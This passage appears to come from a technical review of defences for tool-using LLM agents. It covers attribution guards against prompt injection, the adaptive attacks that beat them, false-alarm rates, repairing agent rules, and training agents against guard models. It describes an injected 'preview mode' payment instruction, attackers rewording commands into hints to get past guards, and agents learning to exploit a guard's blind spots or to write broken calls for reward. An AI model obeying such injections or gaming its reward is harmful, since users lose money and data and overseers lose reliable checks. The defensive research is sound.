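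Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove one thing at a time and measure the effect. They check only privileged actions, such as sending a message or running code, which can do lasting damage. Their measure is the Drop score that Qian and colleagues use for sentences, which is the log-probability an action loses when a piece of text is removed. They compute it for the user's request ($\Delta_U$) and for each untrusted tool result ($\Delta_S$). CausalArmor divides each score by the length of the action, giving $\bar{\Delta}_U$ and $\bar{\Delta}_S$, and flags a tool result if

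$$\bar{\Delta}_S > \bar{\Delta}_U - \tau$$

At the default setting, $\tau = 0$, the guard flags any result that supports the action more than the user's request does. Dividing by length makes no difference at that setting because it shrinks both sides equally, but it does matter when a developer chooses a larger $\tau$ to make the guard more cautious.

Kim and colleagues describe an agent whose user told it to read a landlord's notice and follow the instructions. The notice raised the rent by 100, but an attacker had added a claim that the file was in "preview mode" and that the reader had to send a payment to unlock it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the log-probability of that payment is −5 with the full context, −6 without the user's request and −40 without the notice. The request then scores 1 and the notice 35, so CausalArmor flags the notice.

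CausalArmor has another language model remove the injected instructions from the notice and leave the facts, then has the agent choose again rather than simply blocking the payment. It also deletes the reasoning the agent produced after reading the notice. When the researchers left that reasoning in place, the agent had already accepted that it needed to unlock the file, and it sent the payment even though the instruction was gone. With the reasoning deleted, it went back to updating the rent. Across all the tests, deleting the reasoning reduced the attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

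Closed models often don't reveal the probabilities this method needs, so Kim and colleagues compute them with a stand-in, the small open model Gemma 3 12B. As with AgentDoG's attribution scores, the results may not describe the agent itself. This is less serious for a guardrail, because developers can check directly whether it stops attacks. In Kim and colleagues' tests, guardrails using stand-ins with more than 12 billion parameters stopped nearly all attacks.

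The paper also offers a guarantee. If an episode has $T$ steps and $M$ possible malicious actions, then

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T \cdot M \cdot e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action when the untrusted text is absent, and $\gamma$ how far the cleaned text favours the right action over the malicious one. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and $\beta + \gamma = 10$, the bound is about 0.2%. But a positive $\gamma$ assumes that the cleaning worked, which is much of what a user would want guaranteed.

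Like any Drop score, this one could miss an instruction that an attacker repeats in two places. The default rule offers some protection because the user's request gives an injected action almost no support, so even a small score for a tool result may exceed the request's score. Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker might spread an instruction over many results, but they argue that some passage usually has to trigger the action.

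### Weakening commands instead of removing them

AttriGuard keeps both the request and the tool results but rewrites the results so they sound less like orders. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and direct address into reported speech. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ..." A stricter setting also weakens claims that one action is necessary for another.

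The same agent then chooses its next action from the rewritten history, which keeps its earlier actions unchanged. If it chooses the same tool and arguments, the original call goes ahead. If it chooses the same tool but different arguments, a language model decides whether the call still fits the user's task. If it no longer chooses that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call and warns the agent of a possible injection.

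Only the test uses the rewritten text. When the agent worked directly from it, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 71% to 62%, presumably because the rewriting loses details the agent needs. When the rewriting flattened structures but did not use reported speech, 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with none at the normal setting.

*AttriGuard* defines the ideal measurement as the change in the call's log-probability when the tool results can no longer act as instructions. Closed models don't provide that number, so the guard instead checks whether the call appears again in a single run. One run is weak evidence, as it was for replay, and the chance of a false alarm grows with each call. If a legitimate call had a 2% chance of disappearing by accident, a task with 18 calls would have a 30% chance of at least one interruption. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which need up to 18 calls,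 Llama 3.3 70B completed roughly 20% fewer tasks with AttriGuard.

Two of these papers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash against AgentDojo's standard attack, a planted message made to look like it came from the user. CaMeL, included for comparison, fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any outside data.

| Paper and guard | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Time, relative to no guard |
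|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: none | 32.5% | 53.6% | 1.0 |
| Kim and colleagues: MELON | 0.5% | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Kim and colleagues: CausalArmor | 0.6% | 56.3% | 1.3 |
| *AttriGuard*: none | 33.0% | 57.6% | 1.0 |
| *AttriGuard*: MELON | 0.2% | 54.3% | 1.4 |
| *AttriGuard*: AttriGuard | 0% | 67.4% | 2.8 |
| *AttriGuard*: CaMeL | 0% | 38.0% | 14.4 |

The two papers' times aren't comparable because Kim and colleagues measured them on ordinary tasks, while *AttriGuard* measured them under a different attack. The increase in completed tasks with AttriGuard is probably weak evidence about the guard, since there were only 92 tasks and the method gives the agent no new information about them.

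All three guards work well against this attack, and CausalArmor needs the least computation because it usually skips the computationally heavy cleaning step. However, it reduces usefulness more on stronger models. With Gemini 3 Pro, it lowered ordinary task completion from 93% to 87%, while only 5% to 9% of attacks succeeded without any guard. A developer whose agent rarely meets an attack would lose many more tasks than the guard prevents attacks, although a single stolen payment may matter more than dozens of unfinished tasks.

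None of these guards would reliably catch the payment to Zhang Wei, because they test whether somebody else is steering the agent, and this agent went wrong without any outside influence. The contact list contains no instruction, so the agent would have no reason to pay anyone in MELON's masked run. AttriGuard's rewritten list would still contain the coworker's number, and the agent would probably make the same guess. CausalArmor might flag the list because it supplied the number, but cleaning the list would remove nothing.

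### Attackers who know about the guard

A fixed set of attacks shows only how a guard handles those attacks. To test an attacker that adapts, *AttriGuard* describes the guard to an attacking model, shows the model which calls the guard blocked, and lets it revise its instruction up to 200 times. The test used 61 AgentDojo cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

MELON, which had stopped all 61 original attacks, now let through 82%. PromptArmor, which has a language model delete suspicious instructions, let through 30%, and AttriGuard let through 7%. With 500 attempts, MELON's rate rose to 90% and AttriGuard's stayed at 7%. AttriGuard's 7% is 4 cases out of 61, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 16%. The researchers also tested AttriGuard in its stricter setting.

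The attacks that beat AttriGuard were all meant to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacking model learned to replace the command with a mention that more information was available there. An agent doing research might reasonably follow that hint, so the visit still looked like part of the user's task after the rewriting.

The whole approach is limited because the more freedom a user gives an agent to follow what it reads, the less the user's wishes differ from the attacker's. *AttriGuard* excludes the extreme case, in which the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. It also excludes a smaller group of attacks that don't involve tools. Together, these exclusions removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, so the 0% attack success rate doesn't cover them.

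Kim and colleagues also tested CausalArmor against an attacking model that reads the conversation and writes a new injection to suit it. Attack success fell from 89% to 4% with Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker that adapts to the guard is harder to defend against than one that adapts to the conversation. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew which small model did the scoring could practise against it, and they advise developers to keep the model's identity secret or change the model regularly.

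### Checking just before the reply

*AgentDoG 1.5* proposes a later check for OpenClaw agents, in which the guard model audits the run before the agent delivers its final response. Developers can add this check without retraining the agent, and the guard can assess the whole run at once, as it does on ATBench.

By then, however, the tools have already run, so the audit can't prevent a payment, an email to an outsider, a deleted file or a message posted in the wrong channel. It can still stop a reply that contains private data, dangerous advice or a false claim that the work is done. In the Zhang Wei run, the audit would come after the transfer but before the confirmation message. Replacing that message with a warning would at least give the user a chance to ask for the money back.

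AgentDoG 1.5's 84% accuracy on recorded OpenClaw runs therefore measures how well it recognises unsafe runs, not how much harm the audit would prevent. A developer who wants to prevent harmful tool calls needs a check before each one, like StepGuard's.

### How many alarms are right

On ATBench, AgentDoG 1.5's four-billion-parameter verdict model catches about 80% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags about 35% of safe ones. About seven in ten of its alarms are right, but only because half the test runs are unsafe. Unsafe runs should be much rarer in ordinary use. If a share $p$ of runs is unsafe, the guard catches a share $r$ of those and it flags a share $f$ of the safe ones, then the share of alarms that are right is

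$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

If 1% of 10,000 runs were unsafe, the guard would catch 80 of the 100 unsafe runs, miss the other 20, and flag 3,465 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only about 2% of its alarms would be right, so somebody would have to read about 44 flagged runs to find one unsafe run.

Raising the catch rate would hardly help, because fewer than 3% of the guard's alarms would be right even if it caught every unsafe run. For half the alarms to be right, it would have to flag no more than about 0.8% of safe runs. StepGuard flagged 24% of the safe runs in the hand-labelled NVIDIA set, which would make about 4% of its alarms right under the same assumption. Adding a second check with the same error rates as AgentDoG 1.5, and requiring both to agree, would make only about 5% of alarms right and catch only 64% of the unsafe runs, even if their errors were independent.

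How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after it. StepGuard's scores on a set of actions from AgentDojo imply that it flagged 5% to 6% of the safe ones. At about four calls per task, roughly a fifth of ordinary tasks would trigger at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Yet the agent completed as many ordinary tasks with StepGuard as without it, probably because the agent could revise a blocked call and continue. A false alarm from CausalArmor also does little harm, since it leads to an unnecessary cleaning, after which the agent chooses its action again.

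False alarms are a much bigger problem when a person has to deal with them. *AttriGuard* suggests asking the user to confirm a suspicious call instead of blocking it, which would allow legitimate work on long tasks to continue. But users who see dozens of pointless warnings for every useful one will probably start approving them without reading them. Confirmation is likely to work best for a few serious actions, such as payments to new recipients, where the user has a good reason to check.

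### Permissions or judgment

All of these guards depend at some point on a language model behaving as expected, and a clever enough attack may change that. One can therefore argue that permissions and isolation should be the main protection. An agent without a payment tool can't pay anyone, even if an attack succeeds in misleading it, and a closed network connection would have prevented the break-ins at Anthropic. MELON went from stopping every attack to letting through 82%, which is strong evidence for this view.

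*StepGuard* offers no formal guarantee and recommends using access controls and human oversight alongside its guard. Kim and colleagues advise developers to give agents only the tools they need, require confirmation for risky actions and limit how often an agent can act.

Isolation can make an agent slower and less capable. No attack in the comparison succeeded against CaMeL, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash it completed only 38% of ordinary tasks, compared with 58% for the unprotected agent, and took about 14 times as long. An agent that commits to its tool calls before reading anything can't respond well to what it finds. IPIGuard relaxes the isolation by letting the agent call any tool that only reads data. It completed 74% of ordinary tasks but let through 3% of attacks. These figures come from an older model, so the right choice may be different for newer agents.

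Permissions also can't detect a permitted action taken for a bad reason. For example, an agent that summarises documents and publishes the summaries needs a publishing tool. An attacker who changes what the agent publishes doesn't need any other tool, so a list of allowed tools won't stop the attack. Rules about which sources may determine a tool's arguments can prevent some of these attacks, but enforcing the rules requires either attribution or a system that tracks where data came from.

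Developers should probably rely on permissions for actions the agent never needs, and for harms so serious that even a rare failure would be unacceptable. Judgment is more useful for actions that are usually right. Requiring confirmation for every payment would interrupt the correct ones too. A guard model that recognised unsupported guesses could limit confirmation requests to cases like the Zhang Wei payment, provided false alarms were rare enough that people still read the requests.

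## Using diagnoses to repair agents and their rules

Blocking the payment to the coworker would protect one user, but the agent would probably guess again the next time a search returned three people with the same name. To prevent that, a developer has to make a lasting change, such as to the agent's instructions, its tools, the checks around them or the model itself. A good diagnosis shows which of these to change.

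### Matching the remedy to the cause

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) pairs common failures with remedies. If a tool fails, the software can retry it or switch to another. The guide recommends better prompts for faulty reasoning and a hard limit in the software for endless loops.

Plan, tool and context errors need different repairs. When the plan was bad, a developer can require a confirmation or a check before the risky step. When the agent chose the wrong tool, narrower permissions or a clearer tool description may help. When it misread its context, the developer can mark where each passage came from, so the model can distinguish the user's words from web page text or its own earlier guesses.

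For the Zhang Wei payment, the developer could write a rule that the payment tool may run only if the search found one match for the name, or if the user has since chosen among the matches. The rule comes from the trajectory, in which step 3 returned three matches and step 4 paid without the user choosing one. Ordinary code can enforce most of it by counting the search results and looking for a later reply from the user. The rule would still fail if the search tool missed one of the contacts, or if the agent took a number from memory without searching.

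Other diagnoses of the same payment lead to rules that sound sensible and don't help.

| Diagnosis | Rule a developer might add | Effect on this payment |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Mark tool results as untrusted and ignore instructions in them | None, because the contact list held no instructions |
| Wrong tool parameters | Check that the number belongs to a contact and the amount matches the request | None, because the coworker's number and the amount both pass |
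| Failure to validate a tool's output | Repeat the search and compare the results | None, because the search returns the same three people |
| Excessive privileges | Take away the payment tool | Stops this payment and every legitimate one |

The label "wrong tool parameters" is arguably correct if the user meant the trainer, but it leads to a useless rule because only the user could know that the number was wrong. *AgentDoG* also uses a single label for "unconfirmed or over-privileged action", although a missing confirmation and an excessive privilege need different repairs. A developer should therefore read the step itself before writing a rule, especially because guard models usually get the failure mode wrong.

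### Feeding the diagnosis back for another attempt

A diagnosis can also help the agent retry the same task. *AgentDebug* sorts errors by where in the agent they occur: memory, reflection (the agent's assessment of its own progress), planning, action or system-level operations. The Zhang Wei payment would probably count as a planning error, since the agent remembered the search results and wrote a valid tool call.

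Once the system has found the error that caused the later ones, it gives the agent corrective feedback for another attempt, and can repeat the process. The researchers tested it on failed runs from ALFWorld, a household text game; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and GAIA. It identified the faulty step 17% more accurately than the best competing method, and its feedback raised task success by a relative 26%, which would take an agent from 50% to 63%, for example.

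As with replay, a successful new attempt may be luck, and a general reminder to be careful might have worked just as well. Dubey (2026) separated these possibilities in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. Software recalculated an agent's reported total from its tool results and checked that the agent had made every required tool call. For 55 runs with wrong answers, Dubey reran the agent from the last step where it had gathered facts, using different messages.

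| What the agent received | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Another try and no message | 16% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The name of the check it had failed | 45% |
| The finding, including the recalculated values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Naming the failed check worked best, but most of the improvement over a plain retry came from asking for any check at all. Naming the failed check recovered about five more runs than the generic instruction, a gain of 9 points, and Dubey tested each message only against the plain retry. So the experiment clearly shows that a specific message beats a plain retry, but only suggests that it beats a generic instruction. Giving the agent more detail didn't help. In 26 of the 55 cases the detailed message contained the correct total, yet those messages recovered no more runs than the generic instruction.

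*Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) also tested deliberately mismatched advice. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, agents completed 70% with advice that matched the diagnosed failure, 65% with mismatched advice and 62% with a generic playbook. Those percentages correspond to 118, 109 and 104 of 168 tasks, and the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers think the generic playbook came last because a lot of irrelevant text does more harm than a short, ineffective instruction. On ALFWorld and a set of finance tasks, mismatched advice was much more harmful because it conflicted with what the agent needed to do.

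The form of the feedback matters too. In *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026), every kind of hint drawn from a diagnosis beat a generic retry on customer-service tasks. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software, two kinds of hint each helped agents solve just one more problem than the generic retry did. A third kind, which included only the errors ranked most worth repairing, did worse than generic advice.

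Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, matched each type of failure with a specific request to the agent. An agent stuck in a loop, for example, receives its repeated actions and its unfinished goal, and has to choose an action that makes progress. Across 536 failures in three multi-agent systems, one such intervention at the suspected step repaired 20%. Restarting the whole task repaired at most 7%, even with up to three attempts and, in one version, advice from a critic. The targeted method also kept all the work before the suspected step, so the specific requests may not explain the whole difference.

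A correct diagnosis may not give the agent anything it can act on. *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026) describes an agent working on a cloud system in which one service couldn't reach another. The agent submitted its answer before it had finished checking, which explains the failure but doesn't show what to do differently next time. The researchers' software therefore limits its feedback to steps the agent can carry out, such as collecting more evidence or waiting to submit. Dubey found something similar in a small test with planted faults. A retry fixed four of five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but when the tool was broken, the retry fetched the same broken result.

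After a correction, an agent may avoid its original error and then make a new one. *CUADebug* (2026), which studies agents that operate computers, restarts each run just before the root cause and counts these cases separately. A developer who looked only at task success would wrongly conclude that the diagnosis had failed in these cases.

### Changing the rules that many runs share

Feedback on one run doesn't help the next customer. Agents in a company often share instructions, policy documents and tool settings, so a fault in any of these can cause repeated failures. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DAAF* that the faulty step may not be the part that needs changing. For instance, a search step can work correctly and still return an outdated policy because an earlier rule selected the wrong source.

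They took a telecoms customer-service agent and prepared alternatives for five of its parts: the support procedure, the policy text, two pieces of prompt text and a setting that allows several tool calls at once. On 220 training tasks, they introduced the alternatives one after another in random orders and recorded how each change affected success. The effect of a change $c$ is

$$\phi_c = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R(P_\pi(c) \cup \{c\}) - R(P_\pi(c))\right]$$

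where $\pi$ is an order, $P_\pi(c)$ is the set of changes made before $c$ in that order, and $R$ is the success rate with a given set of changes. This is the Shapley value again, now used to divide credit among repairs instead of blame among errors. Yuan and colleagues then trained a model to predict these effects from the record of a new run. The training data took 5,280 runs to collect, but a new diagnosis needs no replay.

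They tested the result on 114 other tasks, of which the unmodified agent had failed 83 and completed 31.

| Who chose the change | Failed tasks repaired | Working tasks broken |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the agent ran again unchanged) | 12% | |
| A language model that read the full record | 36% | 19% |
| DAAF | 63% | 3% |

The language model was given the whole trajectory and a description of every option. It picked a useful change 41% of the time, compared with 37% for random choice. This suggests that a good reading of the record may not be enough to choose a repair. The model's choices also broke about one in five tasks that had been working.

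DAAF's success may depend heavily on one of the five options, the new support procedure. When Yuan and colleagues applied each option alone, the other four changed the outcome in about 1% of tests or fewer, so the new procedure must have produced nearly all the effects of single changes. The main comparison doesn't include simply installing that procedure for everyone, which might have done almost as well.

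The experiment also shows why developers should test rules together. In 472 of 1,100 cases, the same change helped or hurt depending on which other changes were already in place. Adding a revised instruction to DAAF's choice raised repairs from 63% to 82%. Adding the revised policy text instead left repairs at about 61% and raised the share of broken tasks to 9%.

Lessons about past failures can also cause trouble if they stay in the agent's context when the failure is absent, as Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sentry* (a research system, unrelated to the monitoring company). Removing these lessons from the agent's playbook improved its performance. The system therefore stores them elsewhere and retrieves them only when it detects a matching failure. It saves a new lesson only after confirming that the agent has recovered.

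A standing instruction to ask about ambiguous names might, for example, make an agent question a user who knows only one Zhang Wei. The payment rule avoids this because code applies it only when a name has several matches. The rule also runs before the money moves, whereas a lesson retrieved after a failure would come too late to stop the payment.

### Filtering the agent's training data

Developers can also change the agent's model. *AgentDoG 1.5* used its guard model to select training data for Qwen3.5-4B and generated 32,787 pairs of runs in which an agent faces a danger. In the safe run in each pair, the agent refuses the harmful part and, where possible, finishes the rest of the task.

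AgentDoG 1.5 checked whether the agent in each safe run had recognised the source of the danger, avoided unsafe tool calls and kept to the harmless part of the request. The researchers kept the 28,705 runs that passed and mixed them with 50,000 ordinary tool-use runs so the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

The table adds one ingredient at a time. AgentSecurityBench tests agents against several types of attack, including prompt injection and tampering with memory.

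| Test | Original model | Ordinary data only | With unfiltered safety data | With filtered safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harm score | 57.5 | 45.6 | 31.9 | 20.3 |
| AgentHarm, requests refused | 28.4% | 27.8% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| AgentSecurityBench, attacks that succeeded | 90.4% | 85.2% | 34.7% | 23.8% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks completed | 77.2% | 36.1% | 38.5% | 42.5% |
| AgentDyn, ordinary tasks completed | 49.4% | 25.0% | 6.1% | 6.1% |

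The harm score fell by 37 points in total. The ordinary data, the safety data and the filter each account for roughly a third of the drop. Refusals barely changed until the researchers added the safety data.

Usefulness fell for a different reason on each test. On AgentDojo, the ordinary tool-use data caused the entire drop, and the safety data and the filter each recovered a few points. On AgentDyn, which has longer tasks, the ordinary data halved the completion rate, the safety data then cut it to 6%, and the filter made no difference.

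Ordinary tool-use data made the agent worse at ordinary tasks, even though it raised the model's score on a test of writing correct function calls from 76% to 83%. The model may have learned to write individual calls better while getting worse at completing long tasks. The researchers conclude that filtering "better" preserves function-calling ability, and the score was higher with the filter (81%) than without it (79%). But an agent that completes one ordinary task in sixteen is of little use, even if it writes its calls well.

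A less capable agent can also look safer than it is. The share of successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 10.5% to 4.8% after training on ordinary data with no safety examples. The agent may have become worse at carrying out any instructions, including the attacker's.

The filter removed only about an eighth of the safety runs, so its effect on the harm score is impressive. But the comparison doesn't show that the detailed diagnosis was responsible. To test this, the researchers could have trained one model after removing the same number of runs at random, and another after filtering the runs using only AgentDoG's safe/unsafe verdicts.

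### Using the guard model as a reward

In a second experiment, the agent practised in small simulated environments and received a reward after each attempt. The simulator supplied a utility score $U$ for completing the task, and AgentDoG 1.5 supplied a safety score $S$:

$$R = \begin{cases} U & \text{for ordinary tasks} \\ S & \text{for malicious requests} \\ 0.25\,US + 0.25\,S + 0.5\,U & \text{for tasks with an injected attack} \end{cases}$$

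The reward used none of the diagnostic labels. An agent that obeyed a hidden instruction and one that carelessly leaked a password could get the same $S$, so an agent had to work out for itself what it had done wrong.

The formula for injected attacks also favors usefulness over safety when an agent can't manage both. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that finishes the task safely earns 1, one that finishes it but also obeys the attacker earns 0.5, and one that stops safely without finishing earns 0.25.

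| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harm score | 57.5 | 20.3 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
| AgentSecurityBench, attacks that succeeded | 90.4% | 23.8% | 65.0% | 46.8% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks completed | 77.2% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 53.0% |
| AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | 10.5% | 0.7% | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| AgentDyn, ordinary tasks completed | 49.4% | 6.1% | 19.4% | 22.8% |

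Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning made the agent more useful again, but easier to attack. On AgentSecurityBench, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 24% to 47%. The reward formula might explain this increase, but so could other parts of the training.

The researchers say that using both methods improves safety while "guaranteeing" general performance. That claim is too strong, because the final agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks was 24 percentage points lower than the original's on AgentDojo and less than half the original's on AgentDyn. Reinforcement learning alone may have produced the more interesting result on AgentDojo, where the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before and fewer than half as many attacks succeeded. It did much worse on AgentDyn, so a developer would have to check which test more closely resembles the agent's real work.

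### Learning to satisfy the guard

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, including behaviour that the guard model wrongly approves. If an agent sends private files to strangers and also pays people it can't identify, but the guard detects only the first problem, training would remove the first habit and leave the second, or even strengthen it. The guard would then classify almost every run as safe. If the developer used the same guard to check actions after deployment, it would miss the failures that had survived training.

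The researchers anticipated one form of this problem, in which an agent avoids doing harm by writing broken tool calls that never run, and a safety judge may reward it for that. They excluded runs with corrupted or truncated calls from the training update, so the agent is neither rewarded nor penalised for them. They also trained on related ordinary, injected and malicious tasks close together, so that using one strategy for all of them, such as refusing everything, would earn less reward overall.

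Some evidence suggests that the agent learned more than how to score well with AgentDoG. Its harm score fell on AgentHarm and fewer attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and neither test uses AgentDoG for scoring. But the results don't show whether the agent also learned to exploit AgentDoG's blind spots. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 50 training steps, so they could compare AgentDoG's safety score with an independent one over time. If AgentDoG's score kept rising while the independent score stayed flat or fell, the agent would be learning to raise AgentDoG's score without becoming safer.

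OpenAI's models were rewarded for cheating in training before the Hugging Face attack, which shows that the general danger is real. The fault was in the training environments rather than in a guard model, but training reinforces the use of a loophole in either.

Training against a guard could also damage the evidence that later diagnosis depends on. In the Zhang Wei run, the agent wrote that the user hadn't specified which contact to pay, which makes its unsupported guess easy to spot. If a guard penalised runs containing such sentences, the agent could learn to ask the user, as the developer wants, or it could learn to leave the sentence out and pay the coworker anyway. The *AgentDoG 1.5* experiment provides little evidence about this risk, because the agent trained with its thinking mode switched off.

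A developer can reduce these risks by building a second guard from different data and using it only for testing, not training. Simple checks in code also help, because a rule that counts the matching contacts will still find three however the agent words its reasoning.
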